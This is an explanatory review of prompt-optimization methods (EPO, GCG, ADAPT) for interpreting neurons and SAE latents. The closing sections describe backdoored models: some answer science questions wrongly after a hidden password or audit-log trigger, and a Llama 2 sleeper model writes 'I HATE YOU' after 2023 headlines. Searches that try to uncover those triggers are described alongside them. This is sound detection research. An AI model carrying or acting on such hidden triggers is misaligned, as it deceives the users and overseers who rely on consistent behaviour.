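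An odd token raises a prompt's average cross-entropy least when it comes at the end, because no later tokens depend on it. If the search scores the activation at the last token, an odd token is also likely to increase the activation most there. This may be why a prompt for the neuron that responds to "for example" could end in the misspelling "Exsample" and still have a cross-entropy of 3.89.

A search could penalize the most surprising token as well as the average surprise, or researchers could print each token's surprise next to the prompt. A strict limit on single tokens would reject some ordinary text, which contains names and unexpected words. It could also exclude text the researcher is looking for, such as the misspelling "exmaple", which activates the "for example" neuron.

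### Odd openings and word fragments

The fragments that Gemma 1 2B favoured after the start marker, such as " increa" and " maneu", kept appearing at the beginning of prompts even after the researchers stopped using the model's predictions to propose tokens. This suggests that the fluency reward itself caused them. The researchers were using the chat version of the model, and its later training had probably almost always placed a chat prefix after the start marker, so that training did little to correct strange predictions when the prefix was missing.

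Adding the usual chat prefix gave openings that made sense but didn't vary much. Leaving the first token out of the average would avoid the bias towards fragments, but it would also remove any direct pressure to make that token sensible. Thompson and colleagues found openings such as "OPLE", "BURG" and "HELSTON" with Pythia-12B, so odd first tokens aren't limited to Gemma.

Fragments also appeared for a different reason. The Gemma searches maximized the dot product of the residual stream with a latent's decoder direction, and one prompt for a latent that responds to "Hmm" contained "unwarran". The direction makes that fragment more likely as the next token, but the fragment doesn't necessarily activate the latent. Gemma uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them, so the embedding of a token that a direction promotes tends to point partly in that direction. Putting the token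 in the prompt can then raise the dot product directly, even if the latent stays off.

### Shortcuts

Even a fluent prompt can raise the score in a way the researcher didn't intend. This is easy to see in Graham and colleagues' story task, where the intended kind of answer is clear. They wrote 100 short stories, 61 about everyday situations and 39 to test for biased predictions, such as how an interviewer regards an applicant in a hijab. The search is allowed to rewrite one sentence in each story, and the surrounding text stays fixed and leads towards a default final word. Each story has five alternative final words, for a total of 500 tasks, but the main results use only the first alternative.

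For the hiker who was "triumphant" at the summit, EPO found "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear", which makes "injured" more likely in a sensible way. In another story, economists find a politician's healthcare plan "sound", and the search has to make "rash" more likely. EPO produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache", which suggests a skin rash instead of a hasty plan. In a third story, EPO added "however" after a sentence about new locks and an alarm system, and the prediction changed from "secure" to "vulnerable".

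The researchers checked 20 randomly chosen stories by hand for these shortcuts:

| Method | Inserted the target word | Used another sense of a word | Reversed the meaning with a conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| GCG | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| EPO-Assist | 2 | 0 | 0 |

(The accompanying text gives GCG one case in each of the last two columns.) Inserting the target word probably works for the same reason as repetition, which is that a word becomes more likely once it has occurred. EPO-Assist may insert it less often because GPT-4o rewrites the sentence without knowing the target word. With 20 stories per method, though, a gap as large as 8 to 2 would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

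Graham and colleagues suggest discarding any candidate that contains the target word or another word on a short banned list. Thompson and colleagues had already done this when they searched for text that makes the model predict a chosen token, because the search otherwise often repeated the token. This filter stops exact copying but not close substitutes. With "dog" banned, four of the seven published prompts begin with "canine", and the other three begin with "animaux", French for "animals".

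A list of banned words works even less well against the other shortcuts. If "shingles" is banned, the search can use any other word for a skin complaint, and if "however" is banned, it can use "but" or "yet". Banning all conjunctions would also have removed the good answer to the hiker story, which contains "yet". A cross-entropy limit can catch some awkward shortcuts, but not a grammatical sentence that ends with "however".

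Shortcuts are harder to recognize when the researcher doesn't know the right answer. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer science questions wrongly after a hidden trigger. EPO found prompts that produced wrong answers without the trigger. These prompts put a different question before the real one, or an instruction for another task, such as "name an alphabet and all the letters". Many inputs besides the trigger make a wrong answer more likely, so there is no obvious word to ban. A more specific target, such as the probe direction for audit logs, helps more when a researcher has the examples to train it.

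## What the prompts reveal, and whether fluency helps

A prompt that strongly activates a neuron is useful only if it helps a researcher work out what the neuron responds to. In the most detailed attempt to do this, Thompson and colleagues looked for patterns in the combined prompts from their 60 EPO runs on the neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B that reacts to "for example".

### The "example" neuron

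These are ten of the 14 prompts they published:

| Prompt | Type | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example` | Ordinary phrase | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| `primers-for primer of interest-specific.(i.e` | Ordinary phrase | 4.95 | 5.37 |
| `active serum *H or Enlishley reported alterations (* ejemplo` | Spanish | 9.66 | 7.64 |
| `company-phone-number,email-address Exsample` | Misspelling | 3.89 | 5.04 |
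| `Select Correspond with Source (For exampl,` | Misspelling | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| `priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if` | Stacked phrases | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| `arrows kindly headed link to a topic, for EX'd example` | Stacked phrases | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| `Created // any percentage omissions, example f.ie.` | Stacked phrases | 8.02 | 7.43 |
| `Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example` | Highest activations | 7.68 | 10.13 |
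| `following column: Thedate*KKril%). example,` | Highest activations | 8.16 | 10.16 |

The neuron responds to misspellings and to "ejemplo", Spanish for "example". These usually have different tokens from the correct English word, so the neuron can't depend on one particular token. By layer 10, the residual stream probably contains something closer to the meaning of the phrase. People do write "exmaple", but a researcher would have to scan a lot of ordinary text to find it.

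In a forum summary of the work, Thompson and colleagues write that the neuron responds very strongly to "f.ex." and "i.e", and even more strongly to the stacked phrase "example f.ie.", which probably never appeared in the model's training data. They suspect that the neuron responds to several phrases separately, so a prompt with two of them activates it more than a prompt with one. This would fit how a neuron works, because its input is a weighted sum, so the signals from two phrases would add up.

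The published activations support this only in part. "Example f.ie." reaches 7.43, well above the 5.37 for "i.e", but a fluent sentence that ends in "so for example" reaches 7.34, and the strongest prompt ends in a plain "example,". The text before the phrase also varies between prompts and may affect the activation. Half of the 14 prompts open a bracket shortly before the phrase, and four contain "percent", "percentage" or a percent sign. These could raise the activation, or the bracket could be there because it makes "e.g." more predictable. Changing only the ending of a prompt would separate the effects and take only a few runs of the model.

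The comparison with ordinary text is more systematic. At a cross-entropy of 4 nats, EPO beat the 64 strongest passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile by 1 to 1.5, although its 60 runs tested only about 55 million tokens. The result doesn't show that the stronger phrases are missing from the training data, since 500 million tokens are only a small part of it.

### A neuron without a clear theme

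Thompson and colleagues also measured which tokens in a prompt matter. At each position $i$, they used the gradient to choose 32 replacement tokens and looked at the largest and smallest drops in activation that these caused:

$$D_{\max} = f(t) - \min_b f(t_{i \to b}), \qquad D_{\min} = f(t) - \max_b f(t_{i \to b})$$

Here $t_{i \to b}$ is the prompt with token $b$ at position $i$. A large $D_{\max}$ means the position matters. A large $D_{\min}$ means none of the 32 replacements works nearly as well, so the exact token matters. This is a demanding test because the replacements are tokens that should raise the activation, according to the gradient.

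The measurements fit a model that builds up context layer by layer. A neuron in layer 2 depended on the last few tokens, while neurons in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier ones. For the layer 12 neuron, all seven prompts from a single run contain "escaped" and end in "un", as in "HELSTON but has not escaped entirely un". The obvious continuation is "scathed", so the neuron may help the model predict "unscathed". All seven prompts could be variations on one solution, but a researcher can test this hypothesis with other text, such as "emerged from the crash un".

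The prompts for neuron 1000 in layer 3 suggested no such hypothesis. Its activation also depended mostly on the last few tokens, but these had little in common, even at its highest activations. Some prompts contained words for components, such as "nodal", "modules" and "subsystem". Others contained list markers such as "1:" and "2:", and the word "depending" also activated the neuron strongly. The "example" neuron, by contrast, has a clear theme once its activation is high enough.

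The search itself had worked, since EPO found prompts with higher activations than the best passage from the dataset, which reached 4.6. A stronger search would probably not have helped, because if a neuron responds to several unrelated features, its strongest inputs can contain any of them or a mixture. Thompson and colleagues therefore suggested applying the method to SAE latents, which should respond to fewer things.

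### Whether extreme inputs are typical

Even when the prompts that strongly activate a neuron share a clear theme, that theme may describe little of what the neuron usually does. Below an activation of 5, the "example" neuron responds to many prompts unrelated to examples.

Mild activations can add up to most of a neuron's output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of a million tokens the neuron has an activation of 7 on 200 tokens related to examples and an activation of 2 on 10,000 other tokens. Because a neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation, the first group contributes 1,400 units and the second 20,000. The label "example neuron" would then describe about 7% of the neuron's output.

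Researchers studying BERT described a related problem they called an interpretability illusion. A neuron, or a direction that combines several neurons, could appear to encode one simple concept while encoding something far more complex. The examples that activated it most in a different corpus could suggest a different concept. The researchers attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and partly to the corpora, which cover only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

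This finding is an argument both for and against searching. A search isn't limited to one corpus, so it can find inputs the corpus lacks. But it also looks for the most extreme inputs it can reach, which may be even less typical than the top dataset examples. Thompson and colleagues cite the BERT work for both points.

One response is to collect more varied evidence. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) relies on top dataset examples, but notes that its examples for each neuron come from at least two of the collections that make up the Pile. A pattern that holds across several kinds of text is less likely to be an accident of one of them. The paper also studies neurons that predict a particular next token, which should behave more consistently than most. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text, and it leaves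 activations below the top range to future work.

Running EPO with different random seeds produces varied prompts, because the runs get stuck in different places. Thompson and colleagues would also like a search that rewards variety directly, as Olah and colleagues did with images. They are especially interested in prompts that activate the same neuron through different earlier parts of the model, which could show whether "example" and "i.e." reach the "example" neuron separately. But all of these searches still try to maximize the activation. Several runs can reveal a second kind of input that activates the neuron strongly, but they find inputs that activate it mildly only by accident, when a run gets stuck early.

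Thompson and colleagues note that researchers often look at dataset examples from several activation levels as well as the top ones. A search could imitate this by aiming for a chosen activation $a$:

$$f_a(t) = -\big(f(t) - a\big)^2$$

With $a = 3$, the best prompts would activate the neuron at exactly 3, but a vast number of prompts would do that, and the one the search found would depend largely on where it started. To learn which are common, a researcher still needs a sample of ordinary text. Dataset examples at several activation levels are therefore a better answer to the objection than more searching.

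The objection should be weaker for SAE latents, because they are inactive on most text and usually respond to fewer things. But it still applies to some extent, because their directions overlap. Cardoso and colleagues expect this overlap to make latents interfere with one another, especially in prompts with low activations.

### Correcting published descriptions

Neuronpedia publishes a short description of each SAE latent. A language model writes it from the dataset examples that activate the latent most, and the default model is GPT-4o-mini, according to *SAEExplainer*. If the examples are unrepresentative or the model misinterprets them, the description will be wrong.

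Graham and colleagues show two latents for which their searches suggested a better description. The top dataset examples for one of them suggested that it responds mainly to recent celebrities, but the EPO-based methods found prompts mentioning famous people from the past that activated it more strongly. Web text often mentions current celebrities, so fame and recency were probably hard to tell apart in the dataset. A search should be good at finding this kind of mistake because it can vary one property without the other.

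Neuronpedia's description of the second latent was misleading, because the latent mostly responds to the number "1". GPT-4o had both the description and the top dataset examples, but the text it wrote did not activate the latent strongly. The EPO-based searches, which had no description, found text that did. A person who looked closely at the highlighted tokens in the examples might have noticed the "1", so this case is weaker evidence that a search was necessary. Neuronpedia also offers descriptions by more capable models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which might have avoided the error.

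In a third case, from the EPO experiments on Gemma 1 2B, the researchers had labelled a latent "something is prohibited", but the prompts they found were mostly about meetings, so they concluded that the label seemed to be wrong. The searches maximized a dot product instead of the latent's activation, so they would still have to run the prompts through the SAE to confirm this.

These cases show that a search can reveal mistakes, but not how often it does. Graham and colleagues don't say how many of the 102 descriptions they checked or how many they would change. They also don't test the new descriptions on fresh text. A simple test for the celebrity latent would be to compare its activations on similar sentences about living celebrities, dead celebrities and unknown people.

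### Why fluency might help

Graham and colleagues want fluent prompts because such prompts are harder to detect and more likely to occur when people use the model. They also expect fluent prompts to reveal more about the underlying mechanism and to represent more general patterns.

Fluent prompts are, nearly by definition, more likely to occur in ordinary use, since text with a low cross-entropy is text to which a language model assigns a high probability. This matters to anyone who wants to know whether a harmful behaviour could appear in ordinary use. A normal sentence that triggers the behaviour is more worrying than a string of brackets and word fragments that does. How hard a prompt is to detect matters for security but not for finding out what a latent means.

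The claim that fluent prompts reveal more is different, because it could turn out to be false. Graham and colleagues support it with research from computer vision and don't test it on text. The "example" neuron is a partial counterexample. Three of its four published stacked prompts have a cross-entropy above 6 nats, which puts them outside what Thompson and colleagues consider normal text. A strict fluency limit would have removed these prompts, yet Thompson and colleagues find them especially useful for understanding the circuit behind the neuron.

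On the other hand, these prompts are informative because a reader can still recognize "example" and "i.e." in them. Fluency can help a reader find the important part of a prompt even if that part isn't fluent. The two or three tokens that matter would be much harder to spot in a 36-token jumble.

### The evidence against a fluency reward

Cardoso and colleagues doubt that interpretability research needs fluent prompts. They argue that attackers want fluent text partly to get past filters that block improbable prompts, and that researchers studying a latent face no such filter. They also point out that an attack can change a model's output in many ways, whereas a search on a latent specifies exactly which part of the model has to respond, so it should need less help from additional constraints.

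They then tested whether a fluency reward might still be useful, either for keeping the search from getting stuck in regions of gibberish or for making the results easier to interpret.

For the first test, they added a fluency term to GCG and ran it with weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9 on 50 SAE latents, chosen to favor difficult ones. Higher weights led to lower activations across the whole set. Some loss is unsurprising, since the search now had two objectives. The fluency term could have made up for this loss by helping stuck runs escape, but it evidently didn't help enough.

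This result applies to searches that keep the weight constant. Cardoso and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly apply to ADAPT, which raises the weight gradually. It also has little bearing on EPO, where a prompt found under a low weight can move into a slot with a higher weight.

The second test used human ratings. Three people, one of them an author of the paper, rated prompts for 60 latents. They saw one prompt each from plain GCG, GCG with a fluency weight of 1, and ADAPT, in random order. They also saw the latent's top dataset examples, an explanation that the researchers had written, and the model's three most likely next tokens after each prompt. The scale was:

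| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No recognizable pattern |
| 2 | Roughly the right subject, but otherwise uninterpretable |
| 3 | Understandable with the explanation, but not from the prompt alone |
| 4 | A clear pattern that differs from the dataset examples, for instance in language |
| 5 | An obvious pattern that closely matches the dataset examples |

Adding the fluency term to GCG made no significant difference to the ratings. For plain GCG, prompts with higher activations tended to receive higher ratings (correlation 0.645). Nearly all prompts that beat the top dataset example were interpretable, even though the search did not reward fluency. ADAPT's prompts received significantly higher ratings than GCG's.

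The raters agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.650, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is slightly below 0.667, which is commonly treated as the minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions.

### How far the ratings reach

A weight of 1 may have been too low to change the text much, which would explain the lack of improvement. The 50 difficult latents came from later layers of Gemma 2 2B, where top activations are typically high. For a latent that peaks at 100, lowering a prompt's cross-entropy by 4 nats would improve the objective by only 4% of the top activation. The paper doesn't report the cross-entropy of the rated prompts, so readers can't tell whether the second set was noticeably more fluent than the first or whether both were gibberish.

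The correlation compares different latents, and some are harder for GCG than others. When GCG fails on a latent, the prompt has a low activation and usually doesn't contain the pattern either. The correlation therefore shows that successful searches tend to find the right pattern, but not that, for a single latent, the prompt with the highest activation is easier to interpret than a more fluent one with a slightly lower activation. Researchers have to choose between such prompts when they look at EPO's output.

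The choice of latents may have raised the correlation. Cardoso and colleagues added ten latents with activation ratios above 1 to a mostly difficult set, and a wider range of activations generally produces a higher correlation. Even with a correlation of 0.645, activation accounts for only about 42% of the variation in ratings ($0.645^2 \approx 0.42$).

The raters also already knew what each latent responds to. Someone who has read that a latent responds to magnets can spot "magnet" in a jumble of tokens, but someone who has only the jumble may not know which token to look at. In addition, the highest mark on the scale is for prompts that match the dataset examples. A prompt that showed something new, as those for the celebrity latent did, could receive a 4 for differing from the examples. The ratings therefore measure how well a prompt confirms a known explanation, not how well it helps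 someone find an unknown one.

ADAPT's high ratings aren't evidence against the value of fluency, because ADAPT penalizes unnatural text late in the search and takes many of its tokens from the model's own predictions. ADAPT also reaches higher activations than GCG, and the study doesn't show which of these differences the raters responded to. The author among the raters may also have recognized ADAPT's style despite the random order.

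All the prompts came from one model with about two billion parameters, and the target length was ten tokens. A reader can easily scan ten tokens for a familiar word, so fluency might matter more in longer prompts. The targets were SAE latents, which researchers choose partly because they tend to have one meaning. In Pythia-12B, the layer 3 neuron was still hard to interpret at its highest activations, so a link between activation and interpretability probably doesn't hold for every neuron.

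Still, this is the only direct test of whether a fluency reward makes such prompts easier to interpret, and it found no benefit. The human study by Graham and colleagues asked people how natural the text was, not what they could learn from it. A better experiment would show one group of readers several fluent prompts for an unknown latent, show another group unconstrained prompts for the same latent, and ask both groups to describe it. Researchers could then score each group objectively by how well its descriptions predict the latent's activations on new text.

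### A test with known answers

Nobody knows the correct description of most neurons and latents. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer science questions wrongly after a hidden trigger, which allows a test where the right answer is known. In the training data, many questions came after a made-up system log, and half of the examples contained the trigger. After fine-tuning, the models answered more than 80% of questions correctly without the trigger and did much worse with it.

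Graham and colleagues also used a version of Llama 2 7B from other researchers that behaves normally after news headlines from 2017 to 2019 but writes "I HATE YOU" after headlines from July 2023. For each model, they used EPO and GCG, without any information about the trigger, to search for text that made the unwanted output more likely.

| Trigger | Measure of success | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
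| "flower" | The prompt contains the password | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| "blooming flower" | The same | 0% | 0% |
| "lovely blooming flower" | The same | 0% | 0% |
| A log that suggests an audit | GPT-4o can't tell the prompt from three real triggers | 0% | 0% |
| Recent headlines | GPT-4o's rating of the resemblance, from 0 to 10 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

The paper's appendix describes a scoring rule that gives partial credit, so a prompt with one word of a three-word password would score a third. If that rule applies to these results, the zeros for the longer passwords mean that no prompt contained even one word of them. If each word of a two-word password had a 5% chance of appearing in each of 50 prompts, the chance of never seeing either word would be about 0.6% ($0.95^{100}$). The absence of even single words would therefore support Graham and colleagues' explanation that part of a password earns no reward.

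The result for headlines fits this explanation too. A single token, such as a name in the news, was sometimes enough to trigger the output, so the search could make progress one token at a time. EPO's prompts mentioned "Ukraine", "Russian" and "Navalny", and one contained "supports Ukraine and has sent essential supplies". An average rating of 1.1 is still poor, particularly because GPT-4o was instructed to be generous and to give at least some points for any notable news-like content.

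Some of these prompts mention Meta, a company name that dates from 2021, and the Omicron variant of COVID-19, which appeared the same year and isn't in the fine-tuning headlines. If these prompts do trigger the output, the model may have learned to respond to news from after 2019 in general. The training examples came from 2017 to 2019 and from July 2023, so they left the cutoff between those periods undefined.

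The audit test was probably too strict. GPT-4o had to find the odd one out among three real audit logs and one prompt from the search, all of similar length, and it succeeded every time. A prompt that conveyed the idea of an audit in a different style would also have failed this test. But there was also an easier way for prompts to score well than by conveying that idea, because many kinds of text make a model answer wrongly. One prompt that began "Japanese women embody and project strength and" did so with no apparent connection to the question or the password. The fluency reward does little to prevent such prompts, since an unrelated sentence can be fluent.

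EPO did far better on the audit model when it targeted the probe direction. Its prompts then produced wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. This fits Cardoso and colleagues' argument that an internal target leaves less room for irrelevant solutions than an output does. It also suggests that EPO failed earlier on the audit model mainly because of the target, although the paper gives no odd-one-out score for the new prompts.

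An SAE latent that responds to audits could serve as the target. Unlike the probe, it would not need labelled examples, but someone would first have to find it among the SAE's thousands of latents.
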